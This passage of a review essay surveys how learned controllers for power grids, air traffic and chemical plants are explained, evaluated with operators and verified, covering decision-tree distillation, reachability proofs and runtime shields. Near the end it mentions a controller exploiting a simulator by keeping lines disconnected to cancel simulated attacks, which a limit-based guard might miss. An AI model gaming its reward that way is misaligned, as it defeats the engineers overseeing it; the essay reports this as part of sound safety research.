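A shortlist also limits the answers to "why not?" questions. If an operator asks about an arrangement that isn't on the list, the true answer is that the controller never evaluated it. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero, 2025) describes software that instead removes actions according to the grid's current state. The software gives every invalid action, such as reconnecting a line under maintenance, a probability of zero, so the reason for each exclusion is exact and easy to state.

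Engineers can also reduce the number of inputs. Zetto and colleagues' controller learned faster and more consistently with only line loadings as input than with everything the simulator reports, and its best survival was about the same. On the 118-substation grid, using only loadings would cut the inputs from more than 4,000 to 186, though the study didn't test this. A controller that receives only loadings can't distinguish two layouts that produce the same loadings, and its explanations can't include busbar positions.

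A third option is to explain only the decisions a controller makes when the system is under stress. Many grid controllers already do nothing while every line is below a threshold, often 95% of its limit. Operators can read that rule, so only the remaining decisions need further explanation. The rule can also improve control. In Marchesini and colleagues' tests on 14 substations, a controller trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, kept the grid running for an average of 74% of a month without the rule and 99% with it.

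But a controller that waits for 95% can't prepare for the evening peak while the grid is calm. An explanation that begins at the first heavily loaded line also omits earlier decisions that may have helped cause the problem.

### Regions and levels

Engineers can also divide a decision into steps and explain the broadest one first. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) uses three levels on the 14-substation grid. The first decides whether to act, the second chooses a substation, and the third chooses how to configure it. An operator could read only that the controller would switch at substation 8 to relieve a line, or go on to the details. On the hardest task, the best version learned the two lower levels and used a fixed rule for the top one.

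*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Optimization* (2023) gives each substation its own learned controller and uses a rule to let substations with heavily loaded lines act first. This suits operators, who usually prefer to change one substation at a time.

De Mol and colleagues point out a weakness in choosing the substation first. The choice is good only if that substation has a good arrangement available, so the upper level has to predict what the lower level will propose, and an explanation of the upper level's choice would have to include that prediction. Their method reverses the order, so that each region proposes an action and a coordinator then picks one. The coordinator's choice is easier to explain because it is made by comparing specific proposals.

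De Mol and colleagues tested several combinations of coordinator and regional controllers on grids with 5 and 14 substations. A rule-based coordinator with learned regional controllers would give operators a readable top level, but it did worse than a single learned controller on the two tasks of medium difficulty, so they did not train it on the hardest one. The best combination was a learned coordinator choosing among proposals from simple regional programs. Each program simulates all its local actions one step ahead and proposes the one that minimizes the loading on the most heavily loaded line.

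This makes explanation easier, because every proposal has a plain reason and the neural network only chooses among a handful of proposals. But simulating every action takes a lot of computation, and would be very slow for a substation with 65,000 arrangements. Dividing the grid by substation doesn't reduce the number of arrangements at that substation.

An explanation limited to one region also leaves out effects that cross the region's borders. For example, power rerouted around an overloaded line may load another line in the next region. Saulières notes that researchers developed hierarchical policies mainly to improve performance. Of the 20 works on them in the survey, 12 focus on making the policy interpretable.

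### Showing selected episodes

Software can show examples of a policy in action instead of describing the whole policy. Saulières calls this summarising a policy and says a summary may consist of sequences of states and actions, or of critical states. Summaries give people an overview of what a controller can do and help them compare controllers.

A month on a grid has more than 8,000 five-minute steps. Ten one-hour clips would show 120 of them, or about 1.5%. An engineer could watch all ten clips in one sitting, but what the engineer learns would depend on how the software picks them. Typical clips would mostly show a controller doing nothing. Clips of the most dangerous moments would show more of its skill, but might make the grid seem always close to failure. Neither selection would show an operator what the controller does in a situation that never came up. A fair summary would include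 some failures and an explanation of how the software chose the clips.

### Search trees, graph networks and larger grids

Zetto and colleagues' controller is modelled on AlphaZero and produces a search tree that could help with explanation. When a line passes the threshold, the program simulates sequences of actions. At each state s, it next explores the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

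Q is the average reward found so far after that action, and P is the neural network's estimate of how promising the action is. N(s) is the number of visits to the state, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the action there. The second term shrinks as an action is tried more often, so the search moves on to others. The constant c sets how much the search explores. After the search, the controller chooses the branch in which the grid survives longest.

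Software could turn the tree into a comparison, such as "splitting substation 8 keeps the grid running for two days in simulation, while doing nothing leads to a blackout in 40 minutes". The neural network may matter little to that choice, since a version that searched without learned guidance still kept the grid running for about 90% of the time available.

However, the tree contains only the actions that the search tried. The standard setup allows 250 simulations per decision, barely more than the 203 actions available at the first step. With 73,357 actions, 250 simulations would leave more than 99% of them untried, so an action's absence from the tree would not be evidence that it was a poor choice. Zetto and colleagues tested only the 14-substation grid and left explanation and regional control to future work.

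Graph networks may suit explanation in a different way. They treat the grid as a set of connected points and repeatedly combine each point's data with its neighbours'. After three rounds, the result at a substation depends only on elements up to three connections away, so an explainer can show just that part of the grid on a map. But the network needs more rounds to account for distant effects, and each round enlarges the relevant part. Marchesini and colleagues only suggest graph networks for their benchmark, and Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues tested their graph-based controller on five substations.

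Explanations of learned controllers are hard to test on large grids, partly because few controllers work well there. Marchesini and colleagues tried three standard learning algorithms with the 50-action shortlists. Combined with simple rules, the best kept the 14-substation grid running for 99% of a month, but none kept the 36- or 118-substation grid running for more than 29%. Each training run stopped after 48 hours, so longer training might have helped. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' readable formula does cope with 118 buses, but they did not extract it from a neural network. Dmitruka and Freivalds tried their distilled tree only on 14 substations.

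Even 118 substations may be too few for a realistic test. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a grid of this size "real-size", but Marchesini and colleagues say real transmission systems may have hundreds to thousands of buses.

### Several controllers at once

If each region has its own controller, the reason for one controller's action may be what it expects another to do. In an invented example, a line between two regions has a loading of 1.02, and the controllers North and South can each split a substation:

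| | South does nothing | South splits |
|---|---|---|
| North does nothing | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| North splits | 1.06 | 0.91 |

The two splits together remove the overload, but either one alone makes it worse. North's split lowers the expected loading only if the chance that South will also split is above about 24%. An explanation based on North's inputs alone would leave out this condition. An operator who approved North's proposal and rejected South's would get the worst result in the table. Falcon's joint plans for aircraft were hard to read for a similar reason.

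Value estimates may not reveal the cooperation either. In de Mol and colleagues' system, the reward from a calm period goes to the regional controller that acted last. If North splits first and South second, South receives the reward for the calm period that follows, so an explanation based on North's estimates could understate how useful North's split was.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) describes software that explains the behaviour of teams of simulated robots that each see only their surroundings. The software lists each robot's completed tasks in order and draws one point per task, labelled with the robots that did it. It draws an arrow from each task to the next one done by the same robot, then deletes any arrow that a longer path already implies. If no path connects two tasks, their order is unknown.

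The software uses these diagrams to answer questions. If robots 2 and 4 do task C together, and task A always comes first, it answers that A must be complete. If task B has no known order relative to C, it answers that B "may" need to be complete.

In the largest tests, the diagrams had 7 to 20 points on average, while separate graphs for each robot had 265 to 1,274 in total. This comparison favors the diagrams, because each diagram covers one episode and the separate graphs cover 100. In a rescue task with nine robots, 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams, so a user who saw only a few would miss much of the variety. Still, 20 participants answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the diagrams and 3.1 with the separate graphs. An earlier study, *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023), found a larger gain from explanations that identified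 where robots had to cooperate, with an average of 3.1 of 4 questions answered correctly instead of 0.6.

The method can still produce answers that are too long. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, an answer about when the robots do a task contained 153 conditions, all marked "may". Boggess and colleagues suggest limiting a summary to the robots and tasks the user cares about. On a grid, that could mean one overloaded line and the substations that affect it.

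Grid operators would have less trouble with the order of events, because control centres record when each switch happens. They would still need to know whether North's split depended on South's, which they couldn't work out from the times alone. Engineers could find out by running the simulator again with South's controller switched off.

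## Whether explanations improve operators' decisions

An operator can read a short, accurate explanation and still decide no better than before. Explanations take time to read, and they may persuade people to accept advice they should have rejected. Researchers have to compare operators with and without explanations to find out whether explanations help, and the answer depends on what they measure.

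### What studies measure

Researchers can most easily collect opinions, by asking operators whether they like a display and trust the controller, and how hard they had to work. With more effort, they can test understanding, for example by asking operators what the controller will do next. In a simulator where researchers know which advice is sound, they can count how often operators accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice. They can also measure how well the operator and the controller run the system together, by counting the blackouts avoided or the minutes of delay.

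An explanation that improves operators' decisions may still lower their trust or increase their workload. A clear explanation of a bad proposal should lower an operator's trust, and a display that makes operators check more carefully may add to their workload while helping them catch more errors. In *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*, Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023) call the evidence on whether explainability affects trust inconclusive. Even a clear rise in trust would be desirable only if the trust were warranted.

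Operators' ratings of explanations are also hard to interpret. According to *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the European research project EXPLAIN, designers see an AI model and its explanation as separate, but operators often don't. An operator who gives an explanation a low score may be objecting to the model's advice.

Laboratory tests of understanding are more relevant, but they don't measure decisions. Boggess and colleagues' diagrams and Berning's more detailed displays both improved understanding, but neither result shows that people would have caught a bad plan. An operator who can predict a controller's next action may still not notice that it is a mistake. Finding faults is a better test. The air traffic controllers who watched Project Bluebird's agents did find some, but there was no comparison group.

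### How an explanation can hide errors

In an invented example, a controller makes 1,000 proposals, of which 900 are right and 100 wrong. A decision is correct if the operator accepts a right proposal or rejects a wrong one. Without explanations, the operator accepts 80% of the right proposals and 40% of the wrong ones. A persuasive explanation raises these rates to 95% and 55%. An explanation that better helps the operator tell right proposals from wrong ones raises acceptance of right proposals to only 85%, but lowers acceptance of wrong ones to 20%.

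| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Discriminating explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right proposals accepted | 720 of 900 | 855 of 900 | 765 of 900 |
| Wrong proposals accepted | 40 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 78% | 90% | 84.5% |

The persuasive explanation gives the highest accuracy, but the operator now accepts more than half of the controller's errors. An operator who accepted everything without checking would also be right 90% of the time.

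Whether the persuasive explanation does more good than harm depends on what each kind of mistake costs. It prevents 135 rejections of good advice and adds 15 acceptances of bad advice, so it pays off only if accepting a bad proposal costs less than nine times as much as rejecting a good one. If a share p of the advice is right, an equal rise in acceptance of all advice pays off only when that cost ratio is below

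p / (1 − p).

If 99% of an AI controller's proposals are good, accepting them all does less harm than rejecting them all only if accepting a bad proposal is less than 99 times as harmful as rejecting a good one. On a grid, rejecting a good proposal may mean a few hours of more expensive power, while accepting a bad one may cause a blackout, so the ratio could easily be higher than 99. Researchers call accepting advice without enough scrutiny over-reliance. A study can detect it only if some of the advice is wrong and the study reports the results for right and wrong advice separately.

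### Air traffic controllers who preferred less explanation

ARTIMATION, a European research project, tested explanations on conflicts between aircraft. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, reports the results from 21 participants, who were either experts (instructors and former air traffic controllers) or students who had almost finished their training. The abstract lists 10 experts and 11 students, but the description of the method lists 11 experts and 10 students, which fits the debriefings.

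The advice came from a genetic algorithm, which starts with many candidate sets of routes, keeps mostly the best, and repeatedly combines and alters them. It scores them by how long any conflict lasts, how long the routes are and how many turns they need. Participants saw its solution in three forms:

- A plain display, which the project called the black box, showed the proposed routes, the smallest distance between the aircraft, and the instructions to give, in order.
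- A heat map added green areas for routes that the algorithm had found safe and red areas for routes that led to a conflict.
- A storyboard showed the solution step by step, along with a less efficient alternative and what to do if the air traffic controller waited.

For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one display for 30 to 60 seconds, drew the solution they would choose, and filled in a questionnaire. Everyone used all three displays, in varying order.

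All 11 experts preferred the plain display. Six of the ten students also chose it for future use, while three chose the heat map and one the storyboard. Participants said they understood the solution better with the plain display than with the storyboard. Some average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, show how differently the measures behave:

| Statement | Plain | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
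| I like the new interface | 3.78 | 2.67 | 2.22 |
| I felt confident when using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| It improved my awareness of the conflict | 3.00 | 3.11 | 3.22 |
| It would let me solve conflicts faster | 3.22 | 3.11 | 2.89 |

People felt least confident using the display they liked most, though stated trust did not differ significantly between the three displays. The averages of 3.78 and 2.89 can't include all 21 participants, because 21 whole-number ratings can't produce either figure, though nine or 18 ratings could.

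The experts' main objection was time. They also hesitated to adopt a solution that was not their own, because they might not be able to recover quickly if it went wrong. Some disagreed with the algorithm's strategy of moving few aircraft, because they would often move several so that no single flight suffered too much. Some participants, mostly students, began to doubt their own solution when the algorithm's differed. This doubt could improve or worsen their decisions, depending on whether the algorithm was right. The participants' drawings of their solutions could have shown which happened more often, but Hurter and colleagues report how participants rated their own performance, not how good the drawings were.

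The result is less unfavourable to explanation than the name "black box" suggests. The plain display hid the algorithm's search but showed the complete plan and how far apart the aircraft would be. Designers who favour showing plans and consequences would show much the same, so the experts' preference supports that position more than it supports giving no explanation. The participants also had little practice with the new displays and handled one conflict at a time instead of a whole sector.

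Hurter and colleagues recommend leaving explanations out when an air traffic controller has to decide very quickly, and using them in training, in testing and after unexpected events. They conclude that the project improved performance, but their measurements do not fully support this.

### When air traffic controllers want explanations

Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* that projects like ARTIMATION should have asked what air traffic controllers ("ATCOs") would use explanations for before designing them. They interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries for two to three and a half hours each. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which an AI system proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude. For each of 11 goals they might have, they said whether they would want an explanation.

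| Situation | Wanted an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report afterwards | 8 of 8 |
| Justifying a decision to a supervisor | 7 of 8 |
| Learning from the AI | 6 of 8 |
| Getting different advice for two similar conflicts | 6 of 8 |
| Disagreeing with the advice | 4 of 8 |
| Agreeing with the advice | 0 of 8, with 1 wanting the option |

The participants most wanted explanations where it was too late for them to change the decision. Of the 11 goals, they ranked making sure the advice was safe as the most important, and reports and conversations with supervisors as the least. With eight people, the differences in ranking were not statistically significant.

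Five of the eight saw no need for an explanation when they doubted whether to trust the system, and one said that distrust would make them sceptical of the explanation too. This is a problem for the idea that explanations build trust, because operators may need to see the system perform well before they take its explanations seriously.

Operators save time by skipping explanations when they agree with the AI. But if an air traffic controller and the AI have both overlooked the same aircraft, the controller has no reason to look again. A short warning about what the AI did not consider might be more useful in such cases than an explanation of its reasons.

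Two participants liked the idea that the AI could write a report "in a way that protects me". A language model could easily write such a report, but it would defend the decision rather than explain how the AI reached its advice.

These are preferences about an imagined tool, so they can't show whether explanations would change anyone's decisions, but they help explain the earlier results. Fennedy and colleagues note that in another ARTIMATION test, which used attributions to explain predicted take-off delays, air traffic controllers complained that the highlighted inputs had little operational relevance.

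### Advice in the operator's own style

People may accept advice because it resembles what they would have done, regardless of how it is explained. MAHALO, another European project, tested this with 35 working air traffic controllers in two countries, according to *Learning for Air Traffic Management*. The team first recorded how each controller solved conflicts and trained a machine learning system on the recordings. In the main experiment, the advice followed the controller's own style, the group's average style, or an optimised solution. The display showed the proposed route alone, with a diagram of the possible solutions, or with both the diagram and a written explanation.

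CORDIS lists acceptance, agreement and workload among the measures. According to Fennedy and colleagues' summary, there were main effects for the style of the advice but not for the amount of explanation. An experiment of this size could miss a small benefit, but it gives little support to the idea that richer explanations make operators more likely to accept advice.

*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors*, an earlier study with 14 air traffic controllers, found that both style and display had only small effects on what the controllers did in simulations. In questionnaires, however, the controllers said the richer display helped them see why the automation suggested a solution.

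Acceptance is also a doubtful goal, because a solution can be familiar to operators without being right, or right without being familiar. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* sorts AI systems by whether people understand them and whether they match people's strategies, but it describes a system that matches as "doing the right thing" and one that does not as "doing a strange thing". An air traffic controller who tends to overestimate how fast heavy aircraft climb might get personalised advice with the same error, and would be unlikely to question it.

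CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* reports that the MAHALO participants were open to using the system but reluctant to act on its solutions without inspecting them first. This reluctance lowers the score in a study that counts acceptance as success, although people responsible for an airspace should inspect solutions before acting on them.

### Support in process control rooms

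In a chemical plant, one fault can set off many alarms at once, so operators may need help deciding what to do first. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested a support system that combines a dynamic influence diagram, a hidden Markov model and deep reinforcement learning. The diagram links probable causes, possible actions and their consequences, and changes as new readings arrive. The hidden Markov model uses observable signals to infer a condition that can't be observed directly. The system is meant to reduce workload, improve operators' awareness of the situation and offer them different ways to intervene.

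The operators received this support through an improved interface, so the experiments test the advice, its explanation and the interface together. If operators do better, any of the three might be the reason.

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) found that such support can improve operators' performance and reduce their mental workload, but that their situational awareness may fall as they come to depend on the system's guidance. Bainbridge warned of this problem, and a study that measured only performance would have missed it.

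### Whether people and AI do better together

People who benefit from AI support may still do worse than the AI would alone. Suppose an operator makes 80% of decisions correctly alone, the controller 90%, and the two together 86%. A study will report a gain of six percentage points if it compares the pair with the operator alone, but a loss of four if it compares the pair with the controller alone.

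*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, pools the results of many experiments on people working with AI. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the finding that people and AI together frequently fail to beat the better of the two alone. This weakens the common assumption that involving a person always improves the result. The finding is less decisive for control rooms, because a company may have to keep an operator for legal or safety reasons even when the controller is better on average. The operator may also be most useful during rare failures, which barely affect the average.

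Baek and colleagues' own experiment is an exception to the pattern. In it, 69 participants managed a shop's stock in a computer game. The system is dynamic because each order affects later stock and deliveries can take several periods to arrive. A standard formula from operations research calculated a recommended order, and a language model could adjust it using information about the product and the season. Each participant was to manage three products, with a different division of labour for each.

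| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Formula and language model, no person | 0.482 |
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Person, advised by both, with the language model's reasons | 0.534 |
| Language model, with guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |

People who made each decision themselves, with advice from a formula and a language model, did better than the formula and language model did without them. They often corrected the language model's advice when it failed to account for something. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as on their way, so it recommended ordering too little. The language model's advice did not always account for this, and when it didn't, participants raised the orders themselves.

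People who only gave occasional guidance scored slightly below the automatic system running alone. The gap is small, but it suggests that occasional guidance did not help here. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a better interface or a stronger language model could change this.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. The best arrangement added both the language model's recommendation and its written reasons, so the gain over the formula's advice may have come entirely from better recommendations. A fourth group that saw the recommendation without the reasons would have shown whether the reasons helped.

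A higher average could also arise without anyone benefiting from teamwork, if weak players copied the AI and strong players ignored it. To test this, Baek and colleagues estimated how many people did better with the AI than both they and the AI would have done separately. They could not observe the same person playing the same game both ways, so they compared groups, using the inequality

share who gain ≥ largest value of F₁(t) − F₂(t).

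F₁(t) is the share of people who would score t or less by relying only on themselves or only on the AI, whichever is better. F₂(t) is the share who score t or less when they work with the AI. If F₁(0.5) is 70% and F₂(0.5) is 40%, at least 30% of people must score higher by working with the AI.

The estimates for the three games were 60.5%, 30.2% and 35.9%. Baek and colleagues call these conservative. The inequality is conservative, but the estimates are less clearly so because each group had only about 21 people, and chance alone would often produce a gap of more than 10 percentage points between groups that size. The margin of error for the lowest estimate extends down to 12%. Some participants probably gained from working with the AI, but the exact share is uncertain.

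### Why a single session can mislead

Most of these studies lasted no more than a few hours, but operators may use a tool for years. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic support and found that only 51 dealt with the possibility that people change their behaviour as they get used to it. The paper's own work is theory and simulation, aimed mainly at medicine, but the same problem arises in control rooms.

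They separate four effects, which are easiest to follow with invented figures. Suppose a company tests its operators on the same day, one year after it introduced a tool:

| Use of the tool | Correct decisions on that day |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| Has it for the first time | 88% |
| Has had it all year | 78% |
| Had it all year, then lost it that day | 72% |

The immediate effect is the gain on first use, 88 − 80 = 8 points. The habituation effect is the change over a year of use, 78 − 88 = −10 points. Their sum is the global effect, −2 points, so the tool now does slight harm. The skilling effect, 72 − 80 = −8 points, compares people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it, so the operators have lost some of their own skill.

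A single-session study would measure only the first effect, a gain of eight points. Early results may also underestimate a tool that is confusing at first but that people would later use well. This could be true of ARTIMATION's heat map and storyboard, which the experts had barely used, whereas the plain display resembled tools they knew.

Habituation can take several forms. Operators may follow the advice more and more, whether or not it is right. They may grow tired of false alarms and ignore even good advice. Or they may learn where the tool is reliable, as Procter and Rouncefield observed among British air traffic controllers. Explanations could affect all three. At first, a weak explanation might make operators suspicious and help them reject a bad proposal, but after a year of reasonable explanations, operators may have stopped reading them.

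Running a longer study does not solve the problem by itself. Many trials choose at random, for each decision, whether to show the advice, so participants get used to the tool more slowly than they would if they always had it. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of growing over-reliance, the long-run error in the estimated benefit is

−(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β,

where p is the share of decisions with advice, μ is the share of advice that is right, and β is how much constant exposure increases people's tendency to follow it. With p = 0.5, μ = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the trial underestimates the benefit by 8 percentage points. It may seem odd that over-reliance adds to the benefit, but the model counts every decision equally, so following advice that is usually right raises the average. A grid company would also have to count the accepted errors separately.

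Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some participants always have the tool, some never do, some start using it at different times, and some lose it at different times. This allows researchers to estimate all four effects, but few control rooms have enough operators for it. In their simulations of growing over-reliance, it estimated the overall benefit more precisely than the usual design only when there were at least about 175 decision-makers, or several thousand if habituation was weak.

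It also assumes that the tool stays the same throughout the trial and that participants do not influence each other. But engineers may retrain a controller every few months, and Procter and Rouncefield found that colleagues swap tips about their tools. Companies might get closer to the ideal by randomising whole control rooms, or by regularly testing operators on a simulator with the tool switched off.

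### Explanations for training and review

The best reply to these disappointing results is that most of the studies tested explanations when operators had little time to use them. An air traffic controller with a minute to separate two aircraft can't stop to study how an algorithm works, but a trainee in a classroom or a team reviewing the previous day's incident can.

The air traffic controllers largely support this. All eight of Fennedy and colleagues' participants said that explanations had been very important in their own training. Instructors would pause a simulation to explain a point, draw the traffic, or go through a recording afterwards. The participants wanted detailed AI explanations in the same situations, such as when replaying radar recordings, and only a few keywords during live traffic.

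ARTIMATION's participants also thought all three displays could be useful for training, especially those with more explanation. Some suggested that trainees could start with detailed explanations and move to simpler displays once they knew how the algorithm worked. But two air traffic controllers warned against introducing such tools too early, because trainees might copy the algorithm's strategy before developing their own.

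Explanations can also influence operation before operators rely on the controller. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how engineers checked a learned controller's actions against plant data and their own knowledge of the process. If its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy savings were unclear, they went back to training and refining it. Operators began to review its recommendations only after this stage. This is a trade magazine's account of one project, without a comparison, but it shows engineers using explanation when there was time to act on it.

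The case for using explanations in training still rests mostly on what people expect. Neither ARTIMATION nor Fennedy and colleagues compared trainees who had studied AI explanations with trainees who had not, and the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas had no comparison group. Such a comparison would be cheaper than a year-long trial in a control room. Two groups of trainees could practise the same conflicts with the same AI solutions, but only one group would see explanations. Some weeks later, both groups would handle new traffic, first without the AI and then with an AI that gives some bad advice. If the explanations worked, the trainees who saw them would do better on their own and reject more of the bad advice without rejecting more of the good.

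## Whether extracted knowledge can serve as a safety check

Before a controller goes into service, a certifier can ask for a proof that its policy never brings the system into a forbidden state, which requires the policy to be in a form that software can search. The certifier can also examine how the controller behaves in a simulator, without knowing the reasons for its actions. Once the controller is running, software can block dangerous actions. An operator can also veto a proposed action, but needs information that a person can understand in the time available.

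### How to prove that a tree is safe

Each leaf of an ordinary decision tree covers a box-shaped region of states and gives the same action everywhere in it. Software can therefore work out what happens to all the states in a region at once, provided it has a model that predicts the next state. To check safety, it also needs an exact definition of an unsafe state.

Suppose a room has to stay between 19 and 21 °C. A tree with one test turns the heating on below 20 °C and off otherwise. In each step, the heating warms the room by 1 degree, and without it the room cools by 0.5 degrees. The room may start at any temperature between the limits.

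1. Split the starting range at the tree's test, into 19–20 (heating on) and 20–21 (heating off).
2. Apply each part's action, which gives 20–21 and 19.5–20.5.
3. Combine the results into 19.5–21.

All of these temperatures are inside the starting range, so the same argument applies to every later step. The room stays within its limits as long as the model is right. If the weather can add or remove another 0.2 degrees per step, a room just below 20 °C can reach almost 21.2 °C, and the proof fails even though the tree hasn't changed.

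This method is called reachability analysis. Engineers can also write the tree, the model and the safety rule as one logical formula and have a solver search for a starting state that leads to a violation. The solver may find such a state, which gives them a counterexample to study, or prove that none exists. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) points out that splitting the problem into shorter stretches is often more practical, but errors build up from one stretch to the next and can make the result too cautious.

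Software can check some safety rules without a model of the system. To check that a decision tree for a power grid never reconnects a line under maintenance, it only has to compare each leaf's action with the conditions that lead to it. For Dmitruka and Freivalds's tree, that would mean checking 100 leaves.

### What researchers have proved

Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER's trees on a simplified Pong, in which a ball bounces around a box and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. The neural teacher and a tree with 31 nodes both played perfectly in trials. But a solver found a starting position, with the ball near the edge of the screen, from which the tree moves the paddle back and forth and may miss the ball.

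They found two repairs. One added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in such cases, and the other made the paddle slightly longer. With either repair, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The proof covers games of any length because it shows that a ball starting in the upper half of the box always returns there within a fixed number of steps.

Their proof for the pole-balancing task was weaker because it covered only the first ten steps, from positions close to upright, and used a linear approximation of the motion. They also checked whether the pole settles into a stable balance. Neither the neural network nor its tree achieved this, despite perfect scores, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. A tree distilled from a different teacher, a classical controller with its own stability guarantees, passed this check, but only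 for a small region around the balanced position.

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) extended the pole-balancing proofs beyond ten steps. It tried to prove that six tree policies with nearly perfect returns were safe for 200 steps. All six were proved safe for the first ten steps but none for all 200, and the proof for one stopped at 27. Another policy failed from only 12 of 100 million randomly sampled starting positions. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 0.01% chance of finding such a failure, which is a strong argument for using proofs over trials.

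A proof can fail even when the tree is safe, because the software encloses the possible states in boxes that are slightly too large and may therefore report a violation that cannot happen. The software never misses a real violation, provided that the model is correct.

König and colleagues also use failed proofs to improve the tree. Their software traces each violation back to earlier states, and half of the tree's new training episodes start from those states. On the pole-balancing task, this raised the average proven length from 63.8 steps to at least 92.7. Retraining without the counterexamples reached at least 85.2, so extra training and keeping only trees that passed verification for at least as many steps as before accounted for much of the gain. The average return fell from 496 to 423 out of 500.

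The results were better for the car in a valley, where the software had to prove that the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every permitted start. None of the 12 original trees passed. After retraining with counterexamples, 53 of 60 runs produced a tree that passed, compared with 46 of 60 without them.

Both tasks are very small. The pole-balancing task has only four state variables, yet the software ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs. A 118-bus grid has more than 4,000 observed quantities, and its next state also depends on weather and demand. None of these proofs covers a power grid, and engineers would probably have to limit a proof to a small part of the grid or a few minutes of its operation.

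### When the tree is not what runs

A proof about a tree applies to the running system if the tree is the controller. If the neural network stays in charge, the proof applies only as far as someone can bound the difference between the network and the tree.

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) shows how difficult it is to use extracted knowledge as a safety check. In the paper's simulation, five drones exchange messages while they search a 20 by 20 grid for three targets. Decision trees distilled from the drones' neural networks chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. Software that calculates probabilities then checked the trees against 18 requirements, and they met 16, including all five on safety. The calculated probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%.

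To transfer this result to the networks, Farooq and Iqbal derive the bound

p ≤ p̂ + Hε,

where p is the network's probability of a collision, p̂ is the tree's, H is the number of steps and ε is the share of decisions on which they disagree. As long as the two have agreed on every action, they are in the same situation, so their collision risks can differ by no more than the chance of at least one disagreement. With p̂ = 0.003, H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the bound is about 4.2, or 420%, which says nothing about a probability. To guarantee a risk below 1%, the tree and the network could disagree on no more than about one decision in 28,600.

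Farooq and Iqbal call the bound vacuous and rely on simulation instead. In 10,000 episodes, the networks had a collision rate of 0.2%, close to the trees' 0.3%. This is useful evidence about the networks, but engineers could have collected it by running them without any trees. The result for the trees is not a strict guarantee either, because the calculation estimates the behaviour of neighbouring drones from recorded flights.

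A surrogate can also raise false alarms. The flaw that the solver found in Bastani and colleagues' Pong tree did not exist in the neural network. An engineer who used the tree to check the network would have wrongly reported that flaw, and would still not know whether the network had others.

One way to remove the gap is to convert the network into an exactly equivalent tree, as in *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees*. But such a tree has to reproduce every detail of the network's behaviour, so it may be too large for anyone to read. Engineers can also verify the network itself. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes methods that find a counterexample, guarantee which states the system can reach, or list the unsafe regions. A certifier who uses them doesn't need a surrogate, though the result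 may not help an operator understand the controller.

### Guards that block unsafe actions

A runtime guard, which researchers often call a shield, checks each action before it takes effect. It either replaces unsafe actions with safe ones or restricts the controller to permitted actions. Railway signalling already serves a similar purpose.

Checking only the next state is not enough. A guard that looked one snapshot ahead would allow action A in the earlier grid example, which relieves a line but uses up a substation needed for the evening peak. A sound guard needs a set K of safe states in which at least one available action always keeps the system inside K. It then allows action a in state s only if

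f(s, a) is in K,

where f predicts the next state. If the next state is uncertain, every possible next state has to be in K. Finding such a set for a large grid is difficult for the same reasons that proofs about policies are.

König and colleagues object that shielding moves the verification problem to the guard, which must itself be provably safe and must stay in place for as long as the controller runs. Shielding can still be worthwhile, because a guard may be much simpler than the policy it supervises and its proof remains valid when engineers retrain the neural network. A distilled tree would need a new comparison with the network after each retraining.

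However, a guard blocks only the dangers its designers specified. The trick of keeping lines disconnected to cancel simulated attacks may not overload any line, so a guard based on line limits might not block it. An engineer would be more likely to notice the trick in a readable policy. A guard can also hide a poor controller by repeatedly correcting it, so engineers need to count the guard's interventions and study the states where they occur.

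Readable rules and guards therefore work well together. A guard with readable rules can report that it blocked a switch because the next line failure would have caused an overload. The operator then knows why the action did not happen, though not why the controller proposed it. If the controller is a tree, the operator can look up both reasons. Farooq and Iqbal recommend adding runtime monitoring even after verification, because their results depend on drones starting in the same range of positions as in training.

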